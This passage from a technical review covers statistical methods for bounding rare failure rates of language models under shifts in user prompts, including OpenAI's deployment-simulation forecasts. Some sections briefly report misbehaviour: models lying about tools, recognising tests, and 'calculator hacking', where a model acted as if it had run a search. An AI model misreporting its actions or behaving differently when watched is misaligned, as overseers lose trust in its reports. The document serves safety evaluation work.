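Suppose that 1 prompt in 100 has f above one in a million, and that 1 in 1,000 has f above one in a thousand. Raising N from 100 to 1,000 halves −log T, where T is the threshold that 1 prompt in N exceeds, from 13.8 to 6.9. If each further tenfold increase in N halves it again, 1 prompt in 10,000 has f above 3.2%, and 1 in 100,000 has f above 18%. We could then have predicted from a test of 1,000 prompts, even one with no failures, that some rarer prompts would often cause failures.

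In the main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of the requests to forecast the highest f among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could compute without repeated sampling. They compared their forecasts with a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the test prompts.

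| | Extreme-value forecast | Log-normal forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, highest f | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Forecasts that were too low, highest f | 34% | 72% |
| Average error, chance of any harmful answer (1,000 test prompts) | factor of 20 | factor of 300 |

72% of the forecasts of the highest f were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by a very large factor. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers estimated f by sampling 100 or 500 outputs per prompt and checking for a keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest f would exceed 0.5.

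The danger can come from many low-risk prompts as well as from a few risky ones. If a million prompts each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure, so Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk separately.

Their forecasts assume that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. A weight cap can relax this assumption. If no prompt becomes more than Γ times as common, then at least 1 in ΓN prompts already exceeded any level of f that 1 in N exceeds after the shift, so that level can be no higher than T(ΓN). A shift with a cap of 10 raises f for the riskiest prompt no more than using the model ten times as much would. In the invented example, the 3.2% forecast for 1 prompt in 10,000 becomes a bound of 18%. This bound adds no error from reweighting, but it extends the extrapolation by another factor of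 ten.

### Sampling the prompts that tend to fail

If developers can run new tests, they can choose prompts the model is likely to fail and then weight the results back to the original mix. If the developer in the running example tests another 10,000 prompts, half of them medical, the standard error for the scenario with 5% medical prompts falls from about 0.17 to 0.045 percentage points.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find the risky inputs automatically. The tests used mathematics word problems with varying names and numbers, with about 100,000 versions of each problem. Failures clustered heavily. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of the small model gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7.

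The search uses the cross-entropy method. It first samples all values of each variable equally often, then raises the probability of the values that appear in failures and repeats. The final sample also includes some problems from the original distribution. If these make up a tenth of the sample, no weight can exceed 10, which protects the estimate if the search overlooked some kinds of failure.

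For the same precision, the method needed up to 156 times fewer model runs than ordinary sampling. The gain depends on how tightly failures cluster. For one model and problem, the gain rose from 3.7 times when the model answered by majority vote among four attempts to 16 times with 16 attempts, because voting removes random mistakes and leaves the systematic ones. The method also separated models that look the same on an ordinary test. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 0.061%.

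The search still has to find some failures first, because a round without any leaves the sampling probabilities unchanged. The study excluded combinations of model and problem that had too few failures to analyze. The exact probability of every version of each problem was also known, but nobody knows these probabilities for real user prompts. A developer could apply the same idea to recorded categories, such as topic and language, whose shares are easier to measure.

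### Kinds of failure nobody has seen

The failures already found give some indication of how many kinds are still missing. Suppose reviewers sort the 20 failures in the running example into types, and four of the types occur only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, the chance that the next prompt produces a new type of failure is about 4/10,000, or 0.04%. If every type had appeared more than once, the estimate would be zero, but other types could still exist.

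An input shift with weights capped at Γ can multiply this chance by at most Γ. With a cap of 5, new types of failure could add as much as about 0.2 percentage points to the failure rate, which is as much as all the recorded failures contribute under the original mix. The estimate is rough because it depends on four cases and on how finely the reviewers divide failures into types. It also covers only prompts that the original mix could have produced, so it does not apply to the legal prompts.

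## Bounds that also cover sampling error

The worst-case failure rate of 2.9% for a KL budget of 0.05 nats assumes that the model fails on exactly 0.2% of prompts from the old mix. It accounts for a change from P to Q after release, but not for sampling error in the test prompts drawn from P. Accounting for both raises the bound to about 3.3%.

Correcting for sampling error matters more when failures are rarer. If a model passes all 10,000 tests, its worst-case failure rate is zero without the correction and about 1.6% with it.

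### Why a budget around the sample covers no new prompts

The worst case over all mixes within 0.05 nats of the recorded sample is not a guarantee about future use. A mix that includes even one prompt from outside the sample has infinite KL divergence from it, so the limit excludes next month's use, when users will send new prompts. It excludes even P, the distribution that produced the sample.

Hellinger distance tolerates some new cases, but it doesn't solve the problem. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* that any continuous distribution is at a Hellinger distance of 1, the maximum, from a finite sample, because it gives zero probability to each recorded point. A budget below 1 around the sample therefore excludes every continuous distribution. Prompts are discrete, but long ones rarely repeat word for word, so the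 difficulty is much the same.

The shortcut's guarantee therefore holds only for reweightings of the 10,000 recorded prompts. To cover future use, the developer has to measure the budget from P, whose failure rate is unknown. The shortcut's figure is too low whenever the sample has a lower failure rate than P, which is about half the time.

### An upper limit first, then the worst case

For yes/no failures, a valid bound takes two steps.

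1. Calculate p_U, an upper confidence limit for p. At 95% confidence, this is the failure rate at which a sample would contain as few failures as the real one, or fewer, only 5% of the time.
2. Use p_U in place of p in the worst-case formula.

For 20 failures in 10,000, p_U is 0.29%, and the worst case within 0.05 nats is 3.3%. The bound is valid because the worst-case failure rate rises with p. In at least 95% of samples, p is no higher than p_U, so the true worst case is no higher than the calculated one.

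Step 2 is deterministic, so the same limit on p can be used for every budget and divergence at once. The developer can also report 2.0% for a chi-squared budget of 0.1 and 1.5% for a weight cap of 5, with 95% confidence that all three bounds hold.

Clopper and Pearson introduced this exact binomial limit in 1934. *C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant for language models that retrieve documents before they answer. This variant also works for graded losses between 0 and 1, and gives 0.32% for the running example. Step 2 remains valid for graded losses because, among all losses with the same average, a yes/no loss has the highest worst case.

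Some published guarantees hold only on average over repeated tests. *MiRD* (2026), which covers question-answering systems that return sets of answers, distinguishes its own average guarantee from a high-probability limit like Clopper and Pearson's. One simple way to get an average guarantee is to add one to both the number of failures and the number of prompts before dividing. With no failures in 10,000 prompts, this gives 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. The average of this estimate over many tests is never below the true failure rate, but a single estimate can be. If the true rate is 0.02%, about 14% of tests of this size will have no failures and give an estimate of 0.01%.

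A guarantee that holds on average may also fail after step 2. The worst-case curve is steepest at low failure rates, so an underestimate lowers the bound by more than an equally large overestimate raises it.

### Tests with no failures

If the model never failed in n trials, p_U is about 3/n, the failure rate at which n successes in a row would have a 5% chance. The table shows the bounds for the budgets used earlier.

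| Prompts tested without a failure | Upper limit for p | KL 0.05 | Chi-squared 0.1 | Squared Hellinger 0.0125 | Weight cap 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 1.6% | 0.58% | 3.1% | 0.15% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 1.0% | 0.18% | 2.7% | 0.015% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00030% | 0.73% | 0.055% | 2.5% | 0.0015% |

A hundred times as many prompts reduces the KL bound only from 1.6% to 0.73%. For small failure rates, the bound q roughly satisfies

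q ≈ ρ / (log(q/p_U) − 1)

so the number of prompts matters only through a logarithm. Getting the KL bound down to 0.5% would take about 36 million prompts without a failure.

More testing is therefore a poor way to lower this bound. With a million prompts, the bound is 0.73%, about 2,450 times the upper limit for p under the old mix. A developer who finds it implausible that a new mix would make failures that much more common can add a weight cap of 5, which lowers the bound to 0.0015%.

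### A certificate for black-box models

Weber and colleagues derive a bound for any loss between 0 and a known maximum M. Let m be the average loss under P, V its variance and H² the squared Hellinger budget. If the budget isn't too large,

E_Q[L] ≤ m + 2(1 − H²)√(H²(2 − H²)V) + H²(2 − H²)[M − m − V/(M − m)]

The proof represents each distribution as a unit vector whose entries are the square roots of its probabilities. The inner product of the vectors for P and Q is 1 − H², and average losses are also inner products. The determinant of a matrix of inner products can't be negative, which limits how much the average loss can differ between P and Q. For yes/no failures, the bound equals the earlier closed form for Hellinger distance, so it is exact.

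The analyst needs to know nothing about the model except that its loss has a maximum. Earlier certificates based on the Wasserstein distance also require the model to be smooth and depend on how steeply its loss can change, which is very hard to calculate for a large network. The analyst still has to supply the Hellinger distance, and Weber and colleagues describe estimating it from realistic data as largely an open problem.

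Weber and colleagues' finite-sample version replaces the average and the variance with upper confidence limits. For the average they use Hoeffding's inequality, which adds the same margin whatever the failure rate. With 10,000 results and 95% confidence for both limits together, the margin is 1.4 percentage points, seven times the failure rate in the running example. For a squared Hellinger budget of 0.0125, the bound is 6.2%, compared with 4.4% from the two-step recipe. They note that other inequalities could give a tighter bound when the variance is low.

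The published formula for the finite-sample bound also appears to omit the main part of this margin. With a budget of zero, it reduces to the sample average, which can't be an upper confidence limit. Substituting the two limits into the first formula, as I did for the 6.2%, avoids the problem.

They calculated certificates at 99% confidence for image classifiers, including a large network trained on ImageNet, and for two language models that classify text. To see how tight the certificates were, they generated 100,000 random changes in the mix of classes for an image dataset and a set of Yelp reviews. The bounds held and were clearly higher than the actual losses. A gap is expected because random changes rarely produce the worst case, and the certificate also covers shifts that affect more than the mix of classes.

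The bound was much tighter in an experiment with coloured digits. The training images had one colour for the digits 0 to 4 and another for 5 to 9, and the classifier learned to rely on colour. The researchers then mixed in images with the colours swapped. This experiment is close to a worst case by construction. If the classifier is always right on the original images and always wrong on the swapped ones, a mix with 10% swapped images has a failure rate of 10%, which is also what the formula gives. The result confirms that the bound can be reached, but it is little evidence of how close the bound would be for an ordinary shift.

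### When the weights are estimates too

A developer who already has inputs from the new mix can bound the failure rate for that mix alone. Weighted results need a different confidence limit because a weighted failure is no longer a yes/no outcome, and this limit depends on the largest weight (*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, 2026). For the scenario with 5% medical prompts, the estimated failure rate is 0.68%, and the empirical Bernstein bound, a standard limit based on the variance and the largest weight, gives an upper limit of 1.6%.

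Rejection sampling avoids this problem by keeping each result with probability w/Γ, where Γ is the largest weight. In the same scenario, it keeps all 100 medical results and about 19% of the others. The remaining results, about 2,000 with about 14 failures, all have equal weight, so the ordinary binomial limit applies and gives a bound of 1.1%. This bound is lower even though the method discards four-fifths of the data.

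Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Risk Control*, use rejection sampling with weights estimated from data. Their work dates from 2023, and its aim is to choose a system prompt, the instructions that a developer puts before each user's input. When the inputs shift, the method has four steps:

1. Train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and use it to calculate a confidence interval for the weight of each input. Take the midpoint as the estimate.
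2. Keep each old result with probability proportional to its estimated weight.
3. Calculate a confidence bound for the whole distribution of losses in the results that remain.
4. Loosen the bound to allow for error in the weights. If the widest interval has width ε, subtract ε/(1 − ε) from the lower bound on the share of outputs with a loss below each level.

The method assumes an input shift, a random sample of inputs from the new mix, and input distributions smooth enough for the intervals to be valid. It also requires ε to be below 1.

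The researchers tested it on Flan-T5-XXL, a language model with 11.3 billion parameters. They had toxicity scores for 40,000 replies to ordinary chat queries, and 38,961 unscored queries that people had written to provoke harmful replies. They wanted to bound the median toxicity on the second set with 90% confidence.

| | Median toxicity |
|---|---|
| Bound that ignores the shift | 0.00078 |
| Bound that allows for the shift | 0.01541 |
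| Measured on the hostile queries | 0.00083 |

The bound that ignores the shift was slightly too low. The bound that accounts for it was high enough, but it was about 19 times the measured value. This is one test of one system prompt, and the median doesn't reflect how toxic the worst replies are.

Step 4 is a serious obstacle when failures are rare because it adds ε/(1 − ε) to the failure rate. Even if every interval were only 0.01 wide, this would add one percentage point, five times the failure rate in the running example. Defining a few categories and counting how often each occurs in the new inputs is likely to work better.

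Later work has partly extended these guarantees. Kang and colleagues also prove a guarantee for bounded shifts, and their tightest reported bounds are within about 0.001 of the measured risk. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives a finite-sample guarantee that holds on average, but only if the analyst knows the weights and the weights have an upper bound. It leaves estimated weights to future work.

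Two other papers describe problems with estimated weights. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) constructs an example in which, with probability at least 23%, the old sample misses a small region that the new sample reaches. The fitting procedure then gives that region the largest weight it can. According to *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026), converting text to numbers loses some of its information, which can bias the weights. A larger sample doesn't remove this bias, but the paper relates the strength of the missing information to bounds on performance under the shift.

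### Checking many subgroups or scenarios

A 95% limit is too low up to 5% of the time, so a developer who calculates 50 of them should expect two or three to be wrong. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of limits. The chance that any of them is too low is then at most 5%, even if the errors are related.

In the running example, suppose the developer wants limits for all three categories at once. Each limit then needs 98.3% confidence.

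| Kind of prompt | Failures | Measured rate | 95% limit | Corrected limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 3 of 9,000 | 0.033% | 0.086% | 0.10% |
| Coding | 5 of 900 | 0.56% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Medical | 12 of 100 | 12% | 18.7% | 20.8% |
| Worst input shift within 0.05 nats | | 0.74% | 1.2% | 1.4% |

Allowing for sampling error nearly doubles the worst case for an input shift, from 0.74% to 1.4%. Most of the increase comes from having only 100 medical prompts, and the Bonferroni correction adds little. (The calculation treats the shares of the three categories under P as known, which is reasonable if the developer has plenty of usage records.)

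The corrected limits hold for all the categories, so they also hold for any mix of those categories. The developer can therefore try hundreds of scenarios without a further correction. If 5% of prompts are medical, the limit is 1.2%. Likewise, Zollo and colleagues note that one bound on the whole distribution of losses covers many measures of risk, including the median and the average of the worst cases.

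Comparing several versions of a system requires a correction for the number compared. If a developer tests 50 system prompts and releases the one with the fewest failures, its low count is probably partly luck. Kang and colleagues apply the Bonferroni correction to the settings of their retrieval systems, such as the number of documents retrieved. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) gives the general form for bounds from held-out data, where correcting for M choices fixed in advance changes log(1/δ) to log(M/δ). Here δ is the accepted chance of error.

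This correction is small because it depends on the logarithm of the number of prompts compared. If the best of the 50 system prompts had 20 failures, the correction raises its limit for p from 0.29% to 0.38% and the worst case within 0.05 nats from 3.3% to 3.6%. If it had no failures, the worst case rises from 1.6% to 2.1%.

The correction has to count every subgroup the developer could have picked. With 20 yes/no features, there are 9,120 subgroups defined by the values of three features. For a subgroup of m prompts with no failures, the correction raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 3/m to about 12/m. With 100 prompts, the limit is about 12%, so seeing no failures is only weak evidence that the failure rate is low.

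### Reusing or extending the evaluation set

Developers often test a model, change something and test it again on the same prompts. Suppose a developer prepares up to ten versions, learns only whether each one passed, and releases the first that does. Each new version is tested only if all the earlier ones failed, so only ten versions could ever have been tested, and the correction for M = 10 is enough. With 20 failures, this correction raises the worst-case failure rate from 3.3% to 3.5%.

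This reasoning doesn't hold if the developer reads the failed outputs and fixes those particular problems. The next version could then be almost anything, so no reasonable M covers it, and the results on those prompts will look better than results on new ones. The developer needs fresh prompts to compute the final limit.

An analyst who defines a category, such as "hard medical questions", after looking at the failures can't calculate a valid bound for it from the same results. One solution is to use half of the evaluation set to define the categories and the other half to calculate the bounds.

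Adding new prompts until the limit looks good enough is also a form of repeated testing. If the developer recalculates an ordinary 95% limit after every batch and stops at the first acceptable one, the chance that the limit is wrong can be well above 5%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit that remains valid however often the developer recalculates it. This limit bounds the chance that the next output contains a new type of failure, which the Good–Turing method also estimates.

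Their proof uses an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that this chance is at least u. Each output multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λu if it shows no new type of failure and by 1 − λ(1 − u) if it does, where λ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. If the claim is true, the money doesn't grow on average, so the probability that it ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. If it reaches $20, the developer can reject the claim at 95% confidence.

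With λ = 1 and no new types in n outputs, the gambler has (1 + u)ⁿ dollars, which reaches $20 when u is about 3/n, the same as the ordinary limit for a test with no failures. But with λ = 1, a single new type would nearly wipe out the gambler's money, so the researchers average over many values of λ and many starting times. This makes the limit somewhat wider in the best case.

They tested the method on records of about 5,000 sessions with coding agents, after sorting the failures into 538 types. It gave tighter limits than a Good–Turing limit corrected for repeated looks at the data, and even than one valid for only a single look. On average, the method needed 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new failure type was below 10%. The 10% target is loose because only about a fifth of the sessions were candidates for failure.

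The method also works under a shift if the developer knows the weights and none exceeds a cap Γ. The bets must then be smaller, with λ at most 1/Γ, so the limit after n outputs without a new type is at best about 3Γ/n. For 10,000 outputs and a cap of 5, this is 0.15%, the same as the worst case under the cap in the earlier table. If nothing has gone wrong in testing, knowing the exact weights gives no better limit than knowing only the cap.

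### Near-duplicate prompts

All these limits assume that the test prompts are independent draws. Suppose the 10,000 prompts in the running example are 2,000 questions, each worded five ways. If the model's result is the same for all five versions of every question, the test contains only 2,000 independent results, with four failures. The upper limit for p rises from 0.29% to 0.46%, and the worst case within 0.05 nats rises from 3.3% to 3.9%. If the test had no failures, the worst case would rise from 1.6% to 2.6%.

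Usually the rewordings agree only some of the time. If each question has m versions and the correlation between their results is r, the number of independent results is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With r = 0.5, the 10,000 results are worth about 3,300, and the bound is 3.6%.

It is hard to say how common this problem is in published tests. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, tested up to 14 models on each of four benchmarks. They found that groups of prompts with similar results were more common in the real data than when each model's results were shuffled among the prompts. On one benchmark, the prompts in a group shared a reason for failure, such as poor arithmetic, more than they shared wording. Removing prompts with similar text could therefore miss some of the overlap.

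But shuffling each model's results separately also removes the effect of some prompts being hard for every model, so the same pattern would appear even if every prompt were an independent draw. The finding shows that models share weaknesses, but it doesn't establish that ordinary confidence limits are too narrow.

Ailem and colleagues also reweighted the prompts at random 100,000 times, which changed a model's accuracy by up to 10% on three of the benchmarks. On one of these, the top two models swapped places in about half of the weightings. Statisticians call this procedure the Bayesian bootstrap and use it to estimate sampling error. We would expect a range of about that size from 1,000 to 1,200 independent prompts, so the swaps suggest that the benchmark is too small to separate the top two models.

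How the developer collected the prompts is a better guide to whether they are independent. Rewordings of one question form a group, as do messages from one conversation and repeated attempts at one prompt. The safest approach is to pick one result at random from each group and calculate the limit from those. This discards data but doesn't require an estimate of r.

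## How large a shift to allow for

Every worst-case failure rate depends on the KL budget. With a budget of 0.05 nats, the worst case in the running example is 2.9%, but if the mix shifts by 0.1 nats, the failure rate could reach 4.6%. Testing more prompts from the old mix doesn't help set the budget, because a larger sample doesn't show how far the new mix will be from the old one.

An analyst can base the budget on how much the mix has changed in the past, how much existing groups of users differ, or the judgement of people who know the product. Alternatively, the analyst can calculate the bound for many budgets and report the whole curve.

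### Past changes, user groups and judgement

Usage records show how much the shares of recorded categories change between periods. The three-month change that Anthropic reported was a shift of 0.021 nats, assuming coursework and personal use don't overlap and everything else kept its share. A category shift of that size could raise the failure rate in the running example to about 0.5%.

The same 0.021 nats would give a bound of 1.7% if any individual test result could gain weight, but that bound isn't justified when the divergence was measured on only a few categories. Splitting the categories more finely can raise the measured divergence but never lower it, so the true shift across all prompts is probably much larger. The analyst should measure the budget on the same features that the weights depend on.

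A weight cap that is high enough for a whole quarter can also be too low for a single day, as the eightfold April peak in tax conversations shows. Future changes can exceed the largest past one. If monthly changes were independent draws from one distribution, the next would have a 1 in 13 chance of exceeding the largest of the previous 12. A product launch could make that chance much higher.

Budgets based on user groups tend to be larger. If every group of customers sends at least a tenth of the prompts, the smallest-group rule gives a weight cap of 10, which allows a divergence of up to log 10, or 2.3 nats. Seegmiller and Preum's comparison of WildChat prompts also found much larger differences between places than between periods. When the records identify the groups, calculating each group's failure rate is simpler, since no mix of the groups can have a higher rate than the worst group.

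People who know the product may foresee changes with no precedent, such as a contract with a hospital chain. Few of them will be able to estimate a shift in nats, so it is better to ask them for shares or ratios. A forecast that medical prompts could reach 5% of the total converts to a weight cap of 5, or a KL budget of 0.041 nats. Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, accept that users can sometimes choose a budget from their knowledge of the context, but give no evidence of how accurate such choices are.

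They also suggest estimating the budget from a small number of judged cases from the new mix, but leave the method for future work. This is unlikely to help with rare failures. At a failure rate of 0.68%, a sample of 100 outputs has about a 50% chance of containing no failures.

If no budget is clearly right, Ai and Ren recommend calculating the result for a series of them. The table shows these results for the running example.

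| Weight cap | Any test result can shift | Only the three categories can shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.30% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.40% | 0.37% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 0.87% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 4.0% | 2.8% |

If only the mix of categories can shift, a developer who can tolerate a 1% failure rate can allow for a cap of nearly 6, meaning that any category could become nearly six times as common. Someone still has to judge whether a kind of prompt could grow more than that, but people who disagree can use the same table.

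### Estimating future shift from the data at hand

*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) estimates the budget from the evaluation data. The paper works with prediction sets, which are sets of possible answers that should include the correct one, for example, 95% of the time. Each answer has a score that measures how badly it fits the model's prediction, and the set contains all answers with scores up to a threshold. A failure is a set that omits the correct answer.

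The standard method, conformal prediction, chooses the threshold so that about 5% of the sets miss on recorded cases. This rate is guaranteed for new cases only if they come from the same distribution. To extend the guarantee to every distribution in an f-divergence ball, Cauchois and colleagues invert the closed form for yes/no failures to find the miss rate under P that would rise to 5% in the worst case within the budget. They then choose the threshold that gives this lower rate.

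With a KL budget of 0.05 nats, the miss rate on the old mix must be 0.81%. If the actual shift is 0.1 nats, the miss rate can reach 7.4%, so the protection weakens gradually when the shift exceeds the budget. After a small correction for sample size, the guarantee holds on average over repeated samples.

The method for choosing the budget assumes that future data could differ from present data about as much as parts of the present data differ from the whole.

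1. Pick a random direction in the space of input features.
2. Consider every range of values along that direction that contains at least a chosen share of the cases, such as a third, and find the range with the highest miss rate.
3. Repeat this for many directions.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which the highest miss rate is at most 5% in, say, 95% of the directions.
5. Convert that threshold into the budget that would have produced it.

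A faster version uses regression to find the direction in which scores rise most and checks only that one.

The resulting budget depends on how much the failure rate varies between groups of prompts, and it can be far smaller than the shift in the inputs. Suppose the worst fifth of the prompts has a failure rate of 0.6%, compared with 0.2% overall. If only those prompts remained, the inputs would have shifted by log 5, or 1.6 nats. But an unrestricted budget of 0.0026 nats already allows a failure rate of 0.6%, so the method would set the budget at 0.0026 nats. For a single failure rate, the resulting bound is just the rate in the worst group, but it also covers every other shift of up to 0.0026 nats.

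Cauchois and colleagues tested a fixed chi-squared budget of 0.01 by imposing artificial shifts on nine regression datasets. On five of the datasets, average coverage stayed above the 95% target even though the shifts measured between 0.02 and 3.65. A shift well outside the budget can therefore reduce coverage less than the worst shift within it.

They then used new test sets that Recht and colleagues had built for the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by carefully repeating the original procedures. The table shows how the standard method did on the new images. The last column, which isn't from the paper, gives the smallest KL divergence that could explain each rise.

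| Images | Target miss rate | Miss rate on new images | Smallest possible shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 12% | 0.038 nats |
| ImageNet | 10% | 20% | 0.044 nats |

Even a careful attempt to reproduce the same distribution shifted it by about 0.04 nats or more. All three versions of the researchers' procedure covered the correct answer more often than the standard method did, with prediction sets that were not much larger. This is encouraging because they set the budgets without using the new images. However, the procedure assumes a structure that the differences between the old and new images probably don't have, so it isn't clear why it worked as well as it did. The researchers call how much robustness to aim for perhaps the most glaring open question.

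### A separate budget for changes in behaviour

A single KL budget has to cover changes in the inputs as well as changes in the model's chance of failing on each input. The divergence splits into these two parts:

D(Q‖P) = D(Q_X‖P_X) + E_Q[D(Q_{L|X}‖P_{L|X})]

An analyst who already has inputs from the new mix can estimate the input part of the shift. Ai and Ren therefore reweight the recorded cases to match those inputs and set a budget only for the conditional part, which can't be estimated from the inputs alone.

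Suppose the new prompts in the running example are 5% medical, and the developer allows 0.01 nats for a change in the failure rate within each category. Reweighting gives a failure rate of 0.68%, and the extra allowance raises this to at most 1.5%. A single budget covering both the change in the mix of categories and the change within them would have to be 0.051 nats, which gives an upper bound of 2.9%.

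In simulations with 50 input features, Ai and Ren found that the single-budget method of Cauchois and colleagues often produced infinitely wide prediction intervals. The separate method's coverage was almost exactly on target when the conditional budget was correct. They found the same pattern in data on students' attitudes to learning, income in two US states, and people's willingness to share COVID headlines, where methods that ignored conditional shift covered too few cases and the single budget was too cautious. The developer still has to choose a conditional budget, but the choice is less critical because the separate method came close to its target across a wide range of budgets.

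### Replaying conversations from an earlier model

A direct measurement of how much a new mix changed a real model's failure rate would be a better basis for a budget, and OpenAI's deployment simulation provides one. Williams and colleagues take users' conversations with an earlier model, keep each one up to a randomly chosen user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and GPT-5 Thinking grades them for known kinds. The researchers use the measured rates as forecasts and check them after release by grading real conversations in the same way.

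The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. It excluded business and API traffic and conversations with attachments. It tracked 20 categories. Eleven covered harmful content or conversations, such as harassment and extremism, and the other nine covered behaviour such as inventing facts, lying about tools and showing awareness of being tested.

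Replayed conversations also look less like tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify evaluations, it picked out 5.1% of the replayed conversations, 5.4% of the real ones, and at least 98.9% of each traditional test they tried.

For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered their final forecasts on April 20, when the model was already public but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real outcomes. The team tested three hypotheses.

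| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| The forecasts are more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates will continue | Not supported: better in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average (p = 0.66) |
| The forecasts are more accurate than estimates from prompts that had caused misbehaviour before | Better in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but not confirmatory |
| No new kind of misaligned behaviour occurs at a rate of about 0.003% or more | Consistent with the audit |

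Williams and colleagues think the assumption of no change did well partly because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. They don't count the second result as confirmatory because they corrected an error in the comparison method after seeing the outcomes. Before the correction, the simulation had been closer in 8 of 9 categories (p = 0.006).

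The 0.003% threshold comes from the sample size. The team assumed that the audit would find any new behaviour that occurred at least 10 times in about 700,000 conversations, and that there were at most ten new behaviours. A behaviour with a true rate of 0.00286% would occur 20 times on average, with at most a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than 10 times. The chance of missing any of the ten is then at most 5%. The only evidence that the audit is this sensitive is one past case, "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The audit would have caught it before release.

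OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts and warns that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, where the forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

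### How much of the error came from the change of mix

The team separated two sources of error by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations as well as on those from GPT-5.2. Both replays use the same model and test environment, so the difference between them comes from the change in the mix of conversations. The difference between GPT-5.4's replayed and real replies comes from the environment, such as tools that work differently in the simulation.

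The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any of the 20 categories would have been about 2.5-fold. This figure is useful for deciding how large a shift to allow for because it measures how far one fixed model's failure rate moved when the mix of conversations changed.

But it covers only one change of mix, from December and January to late March. The factor also doesn't distinguish rises from falls, so the 2.5-fold change may have been a fall. Some of that change could be noise, since several of these behaviours occur only a few times per 100,000 replies.

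At the median, a category's rate varied more from week to week within a release than between successive releases, although the largest changes were between releases. Updates to the system prompt and other adjustments explain some of the weekly variation. The researchers had sampled from a long period to cover seasonal changes, but they now think the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts. Averages over a whole release can hide much of the variation from a developer setting a budget.

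A much older mix of conversations still gave useful forecasts. The team replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI conversations.

In a follow-up with five models and 19 categories, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks. WildChat contains few agentic conversations, and about two-thirds of the sample had at most two user messages. Forecasts from an old mix of conversations can therefore be reasonable for ordinary chat but poor for new uses.

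### Reweighting benchmarks at random

In their 2024 study of benchmarks, Ailem and colleagues tested models including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Besides the random weights described earlier, they tried weights based on clusters of prompts with similar results, which moved some models up to five places in the ranking. The effect depended on the benchmark. On CNN/Daily Mail, a test of summarising news articles, random weights changed scores by at most 3% and rarely changed the ranking.

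In later experiments, results on WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better in real use 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Ailem and colleagues drew the random weights uniformly from all possible sets of weights, which makes the average shift about 0.42 nats. The worst shift of that size would raise the error rate of a model that is wrong half the time to 92%, a far larger change than the 10% they found. Random weights have an unusually small effect because they are unrelated to the failures and mostly cancel out, whereas a real shift can make a whole topic more common.

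### Budgets for rare failures

Suppose the 2.5-fold change in OpenAI's data was a rise from 10 to 25 failures per 100,000 replies. The smallest shift that could cause this is about 0.00008 nats. If we allow for shifts of up to 0.05 nats, the failure rate could rise from 10 to about 1,290 per 100,000, a 129-fold increase.

The 0.00008 nats is only a lower limit on the shift, because conversations also changed in many ways that didn't affect the failure rate, and those changes add to the divergence. The change in coursework and personal use at Anthropic alone was about 270 times as large, at 0.021 nats. An unrestricted budget of that size would allow a 67-fold rise in the failure rate. A realistic measurement of the whole shift therefore gives a bound far above the change that OpenAI observed, but a budget of 0.00008 nats would exclude most real shifts.

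The gap grows as failures become rarer. When the failure rate p is small, the divergence needed to raise it k-fold is roughly p(k log k − k + 1), which shrinks in proportion to p.

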